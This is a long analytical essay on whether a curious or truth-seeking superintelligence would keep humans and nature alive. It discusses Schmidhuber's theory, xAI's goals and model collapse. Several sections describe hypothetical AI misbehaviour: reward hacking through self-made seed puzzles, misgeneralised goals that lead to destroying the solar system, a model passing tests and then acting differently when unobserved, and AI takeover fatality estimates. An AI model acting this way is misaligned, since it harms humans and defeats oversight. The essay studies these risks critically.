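They also ask whether a learner can tell in advance where the next discovery will come from. Under two broad assumptions about what kinds of data exist, they prove that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the length of the search since the last one. They measure that length by the complexity, in bits, of the explanations the learner has tried, and each extra bit without success roughly halves the chance. Experiments with three very simple computing systems showed the same trend. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. Other things being equal, a learner choosing between a forest and a particle collider should therefore go to whichever gave it an insight most recently, even if the forest was more fascinating earlier.

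### The machine with a hidden seed

In October 2009, Schmidhuber presented his theory at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the talk live, objected that people who admire a Jackson Pollock painting admire the painting itself, not whatever simple equations might lie behind it. An AI that wanted compression progress would instead want the equations, and would value the painting only as a way to get them.

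Yudkowsky raised a more damaging objection during audience questions. He and Soares set it out in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another page of their online supplement. By their account, Schmidhuber reasoned that an AI whose only goal was to find simple explanations for what it had seen would value science and art, and therefore the humans who produce them. They reply that the AI could meet this goal far better with a machine that produces complicated data from a simple hidden number, called a seed, and then reveals the seed.

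Suppose the machine picks a random 128-bit seed and uses it to generate a million 0s and 1s that look completely random. The AI finds no pattern, so it needs a million bits to describe them. Then the machine displays the seed. The AI can now describe the whole sequence by giving the seed and the rule for generating it, which might take 1,000 bits. Its description is almost a million bits shorter, so under Schmidhuber's formula its reward is almost a million, compared with 200 for the pattern in the earlier example. The machine then picks another seed. Yudkowsky and Soares think such a scheme could satisfy the AI thousands or millions of times more per second than keeping humans around and talking to them.

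This works because the formula rewards the AI for shortening its description but doesn't penalize it for having made the description long. Penalizing every bit it had to add would remove the loophole, but then the AI would do best by sitting in a dark room, where it would have almost nothing to describe.

Under Schmidhuber's own account, curiosity offers little protection to humans and ecosystems. The learner earns rewards for "finding or creating" regularities, because he means the theory to cover artists as well as scientists, so patterns the AI makes itself also count. He also says that a learner will lose interest in something if making it compressible takes more effort than making something else compressible. Working out how a rainforest functions takes more effort than seed machines do, so the learner could lose interest in the rainforest.

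*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also from the supplement, illustrates the general point with an imagined AI that loves symmetrical things. Humans would be nowhere near its best source of symmetry, so it would be a weak argument for sparing us that our bodies have matching left and right sides and that we manufacture a great many car wheels. The AI could arrange the atoms in a human body more symmetrically, and could turn our cities into factories that make symmetrical objects faster than we do.

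Even if an AI had such a peculiar idea of symmetry that only humans could satisfy it, the people alive today would not be its best option. It could clone the most symmetrical person alive or breed more symmetrical people, as farmers bred hens that lay more eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares say the same argument applies equally to an AI that values truth.

Their earlier point about designing diverse AI minds has the same form, and *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* extends it to an AI that wants fascinating minds. Schmidhuber himself predicted, in an interview with the consulting firm BCG (*Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*), that superintelligent AIs would be interested mostly in one another and "not so much in frogs and humans and ants".

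The symmetry argument assumes that the AI would rather have one more of its favourite thing than leave a forest standing. An AI with Schmidhuber's reward would, because each new seed is a new puzzle and earns as much reward as the last. But an AI that valued variety among its discoveries might gain less from each additional seed machine, so it could have reason to keep a forest even if the forest were only the hundredth most interesting thing available.

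### Rewarding knowledge of the actual world

The best reply to the seed machine is that it exploits a badly worded goal. People who value science want to understand the actual world, and they would not count reading out a number they had hidden from themselves as a discovery. An AI rewarded for understanding the actual world would have no use for manufactured puzzles.

One difficulty is that a seed machine, once built, is part of the actual world, so its seed is as much a fact as the number of beetles in a forest. Rewarding information gain instead of compression progress helps, because an AI that knows how the machine works is uncertain only about the seed and can gain at most 128 bits from each machine, however many digits it prints. But the AI would still be rewarded for those 128 bits, and it could build billions of machines.

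Orseau and colleagues show that the knowledge-seeking agent does not treat noise as information. A machine that picks a 128-bit seed at random is in effect tossing a coin 128 times. The agent already understands what the machine does, so it should learn almost nothing about how its world works from seeing which number came up. Seed machines therefore appear to be worthless under at least one exact definition of curiosity. Bonuses for novelty, however, can still reward an agent for watching noise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a learner that would soon stop watching a television with a few preset pictures could keep watching forever if the television kept showing new ones.

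Unfortunately, it may make frogs nearly worthless too. This ideal agent has unlimited computing power, so it can work out all the consequences of a hypothesis. Once it was confident about the laws of physics, it would know every course evolution might take and how probable each one was. The course evolution actually took on Earth would then be largely one more random draw, like the seed. The agent might learn some physics from its first few frogs and very little from the rest.

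No real AI could do that calculation. It would have to watch frogs or run long simulations to find out what the laws of physics lead to, so its makers would need to reward it for discovering the consequences of laws it already knew. But that reward would make the puzzles interesting again, because the digits from a seed machine are also consequences of a rule the AI knows. It would also make the AI curious about pi, whose digits look random although a very short program can generate them. Much of mathematics is like this, and the AI wouldn't need frogs to study it.

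Its makers could instead refuse to reward it for learning about anything it had made. That would rule out seed machines, but scientists also make things to learn from them. A particle collider produces events that would not otherwise happen, and Schmidhuber describes physicists as inventing experiments that create new data. The rule would have to allow colliders and forbid seed machines, although the AI would build both to generate observations it could then explain.

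Perhaps somebody could draw that line. The AI would then earn rewards for finding regularities in nature that it could not yet derive, and the Earth would probably offer more of them than any other known place. Musk's comparison with the rest of the solar system would then hold. But the AI would still weigh studying the Earth against every experiment that the rule allowed, including any collider it could build from the Earth's metal.

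## Making an AI curious on purpose

Developers could try to train an AI to be curious about living things, even if it would not become so by itself. Musk started xAI, now called SpaceXAI, with roughly this plan. In July 2023 he said the company would build an AI at least as smart as a human, with the purpose of "just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023). He wants the company's chatbot, Grok, to keep this purpose as it becomes more capable.

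### Why curiosity and not morality

Musk chose curiosity partly to avoid deciding whose morality to build in. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, shares Musk's unease about giving an AI the values of one person or culture. But he points out that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal, and couldn't reverse that choice if it went badly.

His worry that a moral AI could flip into its opposite is called the "Waluigi effect", after the video-game character who is Luigi's opposite. Alexander sees little evidence for this. OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi, and in Alexander's experience it will praise a series of historical figures but refuse to praise Hitler. Besides, if goals can flip, curiosity can flip too, which would produce an AI that prefers boring moon rocks to interesting humans and sterilises the Earth.

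By December 2026, Musk was willing to choose some values after all. In an interview with Liel Leibovitz for *God Coded*, a Tablet magazine podcast, he praised "American values of freedom of action, freedom of thought", according to Freedom Bunker. He acknowledged that these values are not shared worldwide, but he likes them and wants to "try to imbue AI with those values". Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a longer account of the interview in Chinese, adds that he recalled somebody proposing at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico years earlier that an AI should maximise humanity's collective freedom of action, letting people do what they want as long as they don't infringe on others. Musk thought this was a good idea.

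An AI with that goal would have a lasting reason not to confine people, so it would be safer for humans than a merely curious one. It would do much less for ecosystems, which would survive only if people's freedom depended on them. The goal also brings back the problem Musk wanted to avoid, because somebody has to decide what counts as freedom and what counts as infringing on others.

However, he had not given up on curiosity. Six weeks earlier, he had told his biographer Walter Isaacson that the most important principles for a safe AI were to seek the truth and to be curious about everything in the universe. An October Huxiu article, also titled *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), summarises the underlying hope that such an AI would regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. But when Leibovitz asked why anyone should rank human consciousness above that of a really advanced AI, Musk gave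 a religious reason, unrelated to how interesting people are. According to Christian Today's *Were humans created in God's image?*, he said there was a good chance that God had made us in his image.

### From understanding the universe to keeping people

Musk explained his reasoning at greater length in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said that nobody can understand the universe without existing and being curious. Understanding also requires intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness, so an AI whose mission was to understand the universe would want more of both, in more varieties, for as long as possible. It would also want humanity to continue because it would be curious to see where humanity was going. Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans seemed like separate aims.

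Musk's forecasts support the objection. He expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans in perhaps five or six years, and he thinks humans will eventually supply less than 1% of the total. If they supplied 1%, an AI that wanted as much intelligence as possible could make up for losing all humans by expanding its own computing by about 1%. If there were a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence, a ratio Musk also mentioned, it would need to expand by only about a millionth.

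An AI that wanted more kinds of consciousness would help humans more, since human minds are one kind. It might even protect octopuses and bats, whose experience is presumably very unlike ours, though it would not protect trees unless they are conscious. But it could satisfy this aim by keeping only a small population of each kind, and it might prefer to invent new kinds.

In the December interview, Musk gave another reason for wanting more consciousness. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a computer works out that the answer to everything is 42, but nobody knows the question. Huxiu reports that Musk thinks expanding consciousness will make it possible to ask the right questions. Perhaps humans would think of questions an AI had missed. This could well be true of the first AIs that are slightly smarter than us, but it is hard to see why it would stay true of a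 superintelligence, which would be much better than us at thinking of questions.

That leaves curiosity about humanity's future as the main reason to keep humans. Musk acknowledged that this might not work, telling Patel that "these things are only probabilities" and that he would also remind Grok to expand human consciousness. He wouldn't need to remind it if an interest in our survival really followed from wanting to understand the universe.

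### Truth-seeking without curiosity

Musk usually mentions truth and curiosity together. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* quotes him as recommending "a maximum truth-seeking AI, maximally curious". But these are different traits, since a careful accountant may never record a false figure and still have no interest in wildlife. Musk also says AI should pass a "Galileo test", which the article connects with training models on truthful data so that they tell the truth even when it is unpopular. An AI could pass this test without sharing Galileo's curiosity about Jupiter's moons.

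Musk's case for truth-seeking rests partly on the film and novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his retelling, the spaceship's computer, HAL, has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from learning what it is, so it decides to deliver them dead. Musk concludes that forcing an AI to lie, or to accept contradictory claims as true, can drive it insane. That is a good reason to avoid contradictory orders. But HAL could kill the crew only because its goals gave too little weight to their lives, and removing the contradiction would not have changed that. If HAL's only order had been to reach the monolith as fast as possible, it might also have got rid of the crew to make the ship lighter.

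Patel made a similar point about Soviet and Nazi physicists. They discovered new physics, so they must have been good at finding the truth about it, yet nobody would want them to become ever more powerful for that reason. Musk replied that people stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it, and said that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun was nearly executed for saying he wanted to go to the moon and not make weapons. Patel answered that von Braun had helped the Nazis anyway. Musk's example may show that von Braun didn't share the regime's beliefs, but it doesn't support Musk's argument, because the regime still used von Braun's excellent knowledge of rockets for an aim that had nothing to do with wanting knowledge.

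Accuracy does not guarantee honesty either. An AI must be right about combustion to design rocket engines that don't explode, but it could still lie to the engineers about why it chose a design.

### Slogan, prompt and training

The slogan "Understand the universe" has no effect on an AI until developers act on it. They can put it in the system prompt, the instructions a company places ahead of whatever the user types. The company can rewrite these instructions in minutes without changing the underlying model. A more lasting option is to make the slogan part of the training objective, the score that training adjusts the model to increase. Developers can also change what the model reads during training.

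An AI's behavior can be very different from what its developer asked for, as xAI found with Grok. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the episode in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, and it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that changing the system prompt had not worked because the problem was in the underlying model, and he planned to train new versions on cleaned-up data. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will fix it, because they think training an AI to seek the truth doesn't make it care about truth. The episode concerned political speech and a chatbot much weaker than a superintelligence, so it doesn't show whether training could ever instil curiosity, but it does suggest that a line in the system prompt is an unreliable way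 to do so.

When Patel asked how xAI would keep Grok to its mission, Musk talked mostly about training. He said Grok's basic assumptions should be as true as possible and should not contradict one another. It should learn by testing its ideas "against reality", for example by being rewarded when a technology it has designed works. Engineers should also build good "debuggers", tools for tracing a mistake or an attempt at deception back to the part of training that caused it.

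None of these methods rewards curiosity for its own sake. An AI rewarded for building engines that work would seek information as a means to that end, like the AI with the factory, and would study frogs only if it could learn something about engines from them. If it developed a lasting love of discovery, that would again be luck.

The debuggers could be more useful, if engineers can build them. Musk admits debugging an AI is harder than debugging ordinary software, but thinks it is possible. With a good enough tool, engineers could look inside Grok and check whether it pursues knowledge for its own sake, instead of guessing from its behaviour. They would still have to know what the right kind of curiosity looks like inside an AI.

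Musk also told Isaacson that a superintelligence might absorb hostility from its training text if that text is full of stories in which AI wakes up and destroys humanity, Huxiu reports. He therefore wants people to write more hopeful accounts of the future. By the same logic, training on the work of naturalists might make an AI curious about frogs, but its training text would also include writing by the many people who find frogs dull.

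### An AI that empties the solar system

Alexander argues that even if xAI rewarded curiosity directly, it could still end up with an AI that wanted something else. Reinforcement learning shapes what an AI does by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour. Many different goals could produce the same behaviour, so the trainers can't be sure which one the AI has picked up.

He imagines that Musk rewards an AI for seeming curious and punishes it for seeming incurious. After many rounds, the AI uncovers hidden Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's icy moons, and passes every test. But it may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, with more weight given to whatever humans find interesting. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy everything in the solar system to be certain that it knew every fact about what was left.

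A small calculation shows why the tests would miss this. Suppose there are 1,000 facts about the solar system and the AI knows 400 of them. It wants to raise the share it knows, which is

facts known ÷ all facts = 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40%.

If an AI knows 400 out of 1,000 facts, a mission to Neptune that discovers 100 more raises the share it knows from 40% to 50%. Destroying everything that the 600 unknown facts are about teaches the AI nothing, yet it raises the share to 400 ÷ 400, or 100%.

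An AI that wants to know as many facts as possible, by contrast, gains nothing from destroying things it hasn't studied, and loses the chance to learn about them. But as long as neither AI can change the total of 1,000, every discovery raises both the number and the share of known facts, so both AIs will launch the same missions and earn the same rewards. The difference appears only when one of them becomes able to destroy planets. Even the second AI isn't safe, because it could raise its count by manufacturing trivial facts, much as the seed machine manufactures puzzles.

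In another of Alexander's examples, which involves no destruction, an AI is curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet. It would behave well in training, because there is plenty to study. Later it might forbid people to have children, since it wouldn't be curious about what those children would do and they would only make the world more complicated.

Trainers who had read Alexander could add exercises in which the AI could destroy something, and punish it if it did. This would help with the dangers the trainers had thought of. But the AI might learn to spare only the kinds of things that appear in the exercises, and nobody can safely test what it would do with a real planet.

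In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human eating. Our distant ancestors might have seemed to care about healthy meals, because most of the tasty food around them was good for them. Their descendants then invented tasty foods that are unhealthy, such as Oreos. An AI that seemed curious about the world in training might likewise turn to something else once it could make new things to satisfy itself. The warning is fair, but human experience is more mixed. People have had puzzle books and video games for a long time, and plenty of them still go out in the rain to look at birds. New temptations can weaken an old interest without replacing it, though an AI's interests might not hold up as well.

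Alexander says that every AI company faces this problem, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it harder to solve. An AI that follows orders is useful in an office today, so companies can practise on weak systems before they build strong ones. It is less clear what a maximally curious AI would do there. Companies get some practice from the curiosity bonuses they give language models, but these don't reward an interest in things like Neptune. Some researchers also hope to ask an AI slightly smarter than people to help make later AIs safe, but a curious one might choose to study something else, such as insects.

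### Whose idea of interesting?

Most people would agree that the AI with the empty solar system has misunderstood curiosity. Saying exactly what it got wrong is hard, because what people think is worth knowing depends on what they care about.

Alexander imagines that the most complex and unpredictable thing about humans turns out to be how their fingerprints form, while their food culture follows simply from a few taste receptors. A curious AI might then grow a trillion human fingers in vats and leave people able to eat only nutrient sludge. Anyone who objects that cooking is more interesting than fingerprints is probably thinking of families, festivals and the pleasure of a good dinner, which matter to us for reasons that have little to do with complexity. To make the AI prefer cooking, its developers would have to teach it, directly or through examples, a good deal about what people value.

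People disagree about what is interesting as well as about what is right, which undermines Musk's reason for choosing curiosity over morality. A beetle specialist and a football fan would give an AI very different instructions about what to study, and the specialist's might be much better for beetles. Choosing between these instructions means deciding whose interests count, the kind of decision Musk hoped to avoid.

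Describing the right kind of curiosity might still be easier than describing all human values. Developers would not need to settle the ethics of lying, for example, to make an AI more curious about living frogs than about frog-sized boxes of noise. A rough preference for things that evolved over things the AI made would rule out the seed machine. But it would not specify how many frogs to keep or whether they should be comfortable, so the frogs could still fare badly.

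Developers could also rely on a language model's sense of what is interesting, which it picks up from human writing. But a model that understood people well enough to share their curiosity could probably understand their morality too, so its developers could aim for morality directly. Alexander imagines instructions that tell an AI to be moral according to the concept of morality in human literature, and then ask it to consider what we would mean by this if we were smarter and more honest with ourselves. He would not start with such a goal, because he thinks developers would currently get it wrong. They could get curiosity wrong in the same way, and getting it right would benefit humans and frogs less than getting morality right.

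### How to test a model for curiosity

One way for developers to test whether any of this had worked is to ask a language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a wetland or completing a genetic record of its species, and check whether its answers fit a consistent ranking. The answers would show the model's stated preferences but, like GPT-4o's refusal to spread tumours, would be weaker evidence of what it would do. Researchers would also have to repeat the questions under different system prompts, since a ranking that changed with the prompt would reveal little about the model itself.

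Letting the model act would be more informative. Suppose it runs a simulated nature reserve and can drain a pond to get electricity it needs for other work. In one version, nobody has studied the pond. In another, the model already has a complete record of the pond and everything that will ever happen in it. In a third, the pond has no frogs, only an equally intricate but lifeless pattern, which the model has also recorded completely. If one motive outweighs the need for electricity, the model should behave as follows.

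| What the model wants | Unstudied frog pond | Fully recorded frog pond | Fully recorded lifeless pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Keeps it | Drains it | Destroys it |
| The survival of living things | Keeps it | Keeps it | Destroys it |
| The survival of anything complex | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

A test with only the first pond could not separate these motives. The full test could also catch Alexander's solar-system AI, which might drain the unstudied pond to get rid of the facts it didn't know. But a clever enough AI might recognise the test and leave the pond alone until nobody was watching.

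Developers would therefore learn more from a bad result than from a good one. If a model drained the recorded pond, they would know that its training had not given it a strong enough reason to keep frogs once it had nothing left to learn from them. If it kept the pond, they would have some evidence about that model, and better evidence if more capable models kept making the same choice in unfamiliar settings. But they still would not have seen how a superintelligence would treat a real pond when it had the power to drain every pond on Earth.

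The second version of the test also requires the researchers to give the model a complete record of the frogs, including their future. This is easy to arrange only in a simulation, and nobody has ever made such a record of a real pond.

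## Living originals, records and simulations

The third premise of the preservation argument is that no record or simulation can fully replace living things as a source of knowledge. If an AI did have a complete record of a pond, including its future, it would learn nothing more by keeping the frogs. One of the forum writers who expect almost any superintelligence to keep humanity has defended this premise in five steps.

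1. An agent becomes more intelligent by finding patterns that compress what it observes. Better patterns give it more accurate beliefs, and these help with any goal.
2. A simulation can't supply new patterns. It only unfolds those the AI already has, much as a chatbot's answers unfold what it learned from the internet.
3. The AI therefore needs complexity that it did not generate itself. This is scarce, because space is mostly empty, and stars and gas planets are simple.
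4. Life on Earth, including human civilisation, is the richest deposit of such complexity that anybody has found.
5. Destroying it would cost the AI patterns that might prove useful, so the AI will keep it once its own survival is secure.

In the first step, the writer treats compression progress, which Schmidhuber proposed as a reward, as a means to any goal. The writer compares humanity to Potosí, the Bolivian mountain that supplied the Spanish empire with silver. The comparison is only partly comforting, because the Spanish used forced labour and dug out the best ore.

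### The screwdriver maximiser

The forum writer thinks that even an AI that wants only paperclips would have a use for obscure knowledge. As it spreads through space, it might meet another superintelligence, perhaps one that wants to fill the universe with screwdrivers. Something it had learned from human civilisation might then decide which of them wins. The writer argues that any chance of this, however small, would make destroying humanity self-sabotage.

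But other uses of the Earth also have small chances of deciding the contest. If keeping the Earth alive improved the AI's chance of winning by one in a billion, and turning the Earth into probes and weapons improved it by two in a billion, the AI should build the probes and weapons. The forum writer gives a reason to think that keeping the Earth alive would improve the AI's chances, but no reason to think that it would improve them more than other uses would.

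Knowledge of humans could well be useful against such a rival, because an evolved species may have built the rival too, and humanity is the only known example of a species that builds AI. But the AI could learn much about humans from history books, computer files and brain scans. So the rival gives the AI a reason to keep people alive only if the second step is right and the AI can't learn the rest by simulation.

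### Can a simulation teach anything new?

Some experiments on language models seem to support the second step. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it write a replacement for the whole training set. They trained the next model on the replacement and repeated this for nine generations. They tested each model on real Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on real text scored 34. Its successors, which were trained on none of that text, scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

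Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. The main cause is that rare things drop out of a limited sample. Suppose a model learns from 100 sightings of forest animals, one of which is a lynx, and then generates 100 sightings of its own in the same proportions. The chance that none of them is a lynx is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

If that happens, the next model has no information about lynxes, and no later model can recover it. Models also make mistakes in fitting their data, and later models inherit those mistakes. In a simplified mathematical case, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variety in the data eventually shrinks to nothing.

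A superintelligence that learned only from its own simulations might likewise forget the lynx, but it could prevent this with little effort. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in each new generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models of various sizes and designs collapse when generated data replace the real data, but not when generated data are added to the real data. Changing the training method can also help. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a different measure of error to minimize during training, which lessened collapse in tests that included the language models LLaMA 3 and Gemma 3.

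To avoid collapse, then, an AI has to keep its old observations of the forest, which it can do without keeping the forest. But it needs the forest to make new observations. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) cites earlier work in which models that trained on their own output got worse unless they received enough fresh real data in each generation. Shumailov and colleagues also want a continuing supply of human text. A preserved library from 2020 contains nothing about 2026, so an AI would also need new information to keep up with human affairs.

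A chess program that plays against itself can discover a great deal, though the forum writer calls self-play sterile because the program only discovers what follows from rules it already has. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess and no human games. After playing against itself for a few hours, it was better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. The rules of chess fit on a page and in a sense determine every good move, but nobody can find the good moves just by reading the rules.

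Language models can learn in a similar way. In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere built Absolute Zero, a system in which a language model sets itself programming problems and tries to solve them. A computer runs the code and checks the answers. The model improved on tests of both programming and mathematics without practising on problems written by people, although it had learned from human text before this training.

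Both systems had a reliable way to check their results, because the rules of chess determine who has won and running a program shows what it does. An AI can't check a simulated forest this way unless it can compare it with a real one. If the AI doesn't know that a certain orchid needs a certain fungus, its simulated orchids may do well without the fungus, and nothing in the simulation will reveal the mistake. The AI can therefore use a simulation to learn what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they are true. This is a weaker claim than the forum writer's second step, but it gives the AI a good reason to keep observing real forests until its assumptions are accurate.

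### How much is there to record?

If living things contained more information than anybody could store, the AI would have to leave much of it where it was. In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) multiply the number of cells in each major group of organisms by the average length of its genome, and get a total of 5.3 × 10^31 million DNA letters, give or take 3.6 × 10^31 million. They calculate that storing this would take about 10^21 computers like the largest of the time. Plants hold about two thirds of the DNA, bacteria and similar microbes hold most of the rest, and animals hold less than 1%.

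The total counts every letter of DNA in every cell as a separate piece of information, so nearly all of it is repetition. A tree contains billions of copies of almost the same genome. Landenmark and colleagues argue that the copies should count because even identical organisms interact differently with their surroundings, and because most species die out if their population falls too low. These are good reasons to think that a forest needs many trees, but an AI that has read one copy of a genome learns no more genetics from an identical one.

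A rough calculation shows how much of the biosphere's DNA is repeated. Suppose there are 10 million species of plants, animals and fungi, each with a genome as long as the average plant's, about 6 billion letters. Add a trillion species of microbe, a very high estimate, with 3.2 million letters each. One genome from every species would then come to about 3.3 × 10^18 letters and weigh about 3 milligrams. The biosphere contains about 50 billion tonnes of DNA, more than 10^19 times as much. Members of a species differ, so the AI would want more than one genome from each, but a thousand from each would still weigh only about 3 grams.

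Brains are harder to record. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain would need more than a million times as much space. Most of this is detail that the AI might not want. It could instead keep a list of which brain cells connect to which. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, so it takes about 37 bits to specify any one of them. If the brain has 100 trillion connections, the list needs

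100 trillion × 37 bits ≈ 460 terabytes,

without the strength of each connection. DNA can store two bits per letter, so the table also gives the weight of each record if the AI wrote it in DNA.

| Record | Size in bytes | Weight as DNA |
|---|---|---|
| One human genome | 8 × 10^8 | 3 trillionths of a gram |
| One genome from every species | 8 × 10^17 | 3 milligrams |
| One person's brain connections | 5 × 10^14 | 2 millionths of a gram |
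| Everybody's brain connections | 4 × 10^24 | 15 kilograms |
| All DNA in the biosphere, with every copy | 1 × 10^37 | 50 billion tonnes |

These estimates are accurate to the nearest power of ten at best. Even so, an AI that could make such records could easily store them, since a list of every connection in every human brain would fit in a suitcase.

It is less clear whether the stored records would be useful. Biologists mapped the nervous system of a tiny worm with 302 nerve cells in 1986, and decades later they still could not predict everything the worm does from the map. The map lacks information such as how strongly the cells affect one another and how chemicals in the body change those effects. A superintelligence would presumably collect more of this information, but it would first have to find out what mattered, and studying living worms is the obvious way to do that.

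### What a record would miss

If two forests differ in a way the AI cares about but their records are identical, the records have lost something. Suppose two herds of elephants have the same genes. In one, the old females remember where to find water in a drought. In the other, hunters have shot the old females, and no elephant remembers. The herds' DNA archives would be identical. Detailed brain scans might show the difference, but they would still leave out the water, the weather and the hunters.

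An ecosystem contains a great deal of this kind of information, such as which seeds lie in which patch of soil and which fox has learned to open which bin. Nobody has a good estimate of the total. To record it all, the AI would need to find and examine every organism, including those of species that no biologist has described.

An AI could scan a forest without understanding what it was recording, and interpret the scans later. A person who can't read Chinese can still preserve Chinese books, and people began storing DNA in the 1970s, decades before anyone could read a whole genome. But the AI could only scan what its instruments could detect, and it would not always know what they had missed.

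Even a perfect record would stop on the day the AI made it. If the AI wanted to know what elephants would do next year, it would have to calculate this from the record or wait and observe them.

### Processes without shortcuts

Some processes are easy to predict because there is a shortcut. Nobody has to watch a clock for a million minutes to find out where its minute hand will end up. Dividing a million by 60 leaves a remainder of 40, so the hand will be 40 minutes ahead of where it started.

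Some processes have to run before anybody can know how they turn out. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, called them computationally irreducible. In the 1980s he studied an example that starts with a long row of squares, all white except for a black one in the middle. A simple rule determines the next row, in which the colour of each square depends on the colours of the square above it and that square's two neighbours. The middle column soon looks random, and nobody has found a formula that gives the colour of the middle square in the millionth row without working through the rows before it.

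Forests and societies may well be like this in many respects. If they are, even a superintelligence could not deduce the next thousand years of human history from a formula, however much it knew about people, and would have to let that history happen somewhere to learn how it goes.

This favours letting the process run, but it doesn't have to run in living things. A computer can work through Wolfram's squares far faster than a person with a pencil and get the same answer. With an accurate enough scan of the Earth, an AI could in principle simulate a thousand years of history in an afternoon. It could also rerun those years without wolves or without money, which nobody can do with the real Earth.

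The advantage of the living world, which runs on sunlight, is that it probably needs far less matter and energy than a simulation that followed every molecule. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that if cells were copying all of the biosphere's DNA into RNA at once, at about 30 letters a second, they would process a total of about 10^39 letters a second. They put this at 10^22 times the processing power of the fastest supercomputer of the time, although they stress that cells use much less of their DNA at any one moment. The comparison is also loose because copying a letter is very different from doing a sum on a computer. But the simulation would have to reproduce all of this copying and everything else that cells do.

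A molecule-by-molecule simulation would also need an equally exact starting point. In a system as sensitive as the weather, a tiny error in the first measurement grows until the forecast is useless. A simulated Earth would therefore soon diverge from the real one. It might still show accurately how planets like Earth tend to behave, just as a climate model can predict warmer summers without predicting rain on a particular Tuesday.

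### Samples, scans and aliens

An AI that needed only general truths about people could therefore manage with much less than an exact copy of the Earth. Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that it might dissect a few thousand humans to learn the basic principles, then simulate people in contrived situations. The simulated people need not be detailed. Each citizen in the computer game SimCity is little more than a set of preferences about traffic, which is enough for studying traffic jams. Alexander doesn't know whether simulated people would be conscious, and says a merely curious AI wouldn't care.

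Such simple simulations need little computing power because they leave things out, so a city planner could not use them to study grief. The AI would have to check its simulations against real people, at least until it trusted the simulations, but it would not need eight billion people to do so. A random survey of 1,000 people usually measures an opinion to within about 3 percentage points, and surveying 100,000 only reduces the error to about 0.3 points. A small living population could answer many of the AI's questions, though not questions about how billions of people behave together.

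Frozen samples would take up even less room, but turning them back into animals is difficult. In 2003, scientists used frozen cells to clone a Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat that had died out three years earlier, and the kid died within minutes of its birth. They also needed a living goat to carry it. Landenmark and colleagues describe such efforts as still in their infancy. A superintelligence might do much better, in which case it could store the ibex as frozen cells and use its mountain habitat for something else.

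An AI with no curiosity might still keep a record of humanity to sell. Soares has suggested that a paperclip-maker might scan human brains before killing everybody and save the scans, in case it later met aliens who would trade paperclips for them. Friendly aliens might then revive the people in the scans and give them somewhere to live. Storing the data would take so few resources that even a small chance of such a sale would justify it. The AI would have to be able to make the scans, though, and a young AI might leave people alone until it could.

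Customers might instead pay for living people. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that an AI might keep humans alive because aliens it met would compensate it for doing so, or because it cared about them a little. If misaligned AIs took over, the essay puts expected deaths at about half of the people alive and the chance of human extinction at 25%. These figures are one forecaster's guesses, and they also reflect other reasons an AI might have to kill or spare people.

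In this scenario, what the AI preserves depends on what its alien customers want. Aliens who cared about human lives and could revive scanned people might accept scans, and the AI would then choose whichever took fewer resources to supply. If they thought a revived scan was only a copy of a person who had died, they would pay for people who had never been killed. In both cases, the AI would need only a reasonable hope of meeting someone who cared about humans, even if it didn't find them interesting itself. It would have the same reason to keep lions and beetles only if that customer valued them too.

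### When only the original will do

The strongest case for keeping the originals concerns an AI that wants to follow in detail how the Earth's actual history unfolds. Its records can't include events that haven't happened yet, and a simulation could supply them only if the AI could measure the Earth almost perfectly and had the resources to run an equally complicated copy. Musk's hope that an AI would be curious to see where humanity is going fits this case well. An AI that only wanted to know how societies of intelligent apes tend to develop would probably learn more from a thousand rough simulations and a few villages than from one Earth.

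Even the first AI could avoid being ignorant of the Earth's future by making sure the Earth had no future, much like Alexander's AI with the empty solar system. To have a reason to keep the Earth, it must therefore want more history to discover. Rewarding it for each new discovery could make it want this, but a world it designed would also have a history, which it could learn only by running that world. The AI would keep the Earth for its history only if it preferred the Earth's history to that of a world it designed.

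## Keeping the chance to learn later

An AI with no preference for the Earth's own history might still have a reason to leave the planet alone for a while. Extinction is permanent, or nearly so, and the AI might later find that it needs something it destroyed. This is probably the strongest argument for the forum writers who expect even a paperclip-maker to spare us, because it doesn't require the AI to value discovery for its own sake.

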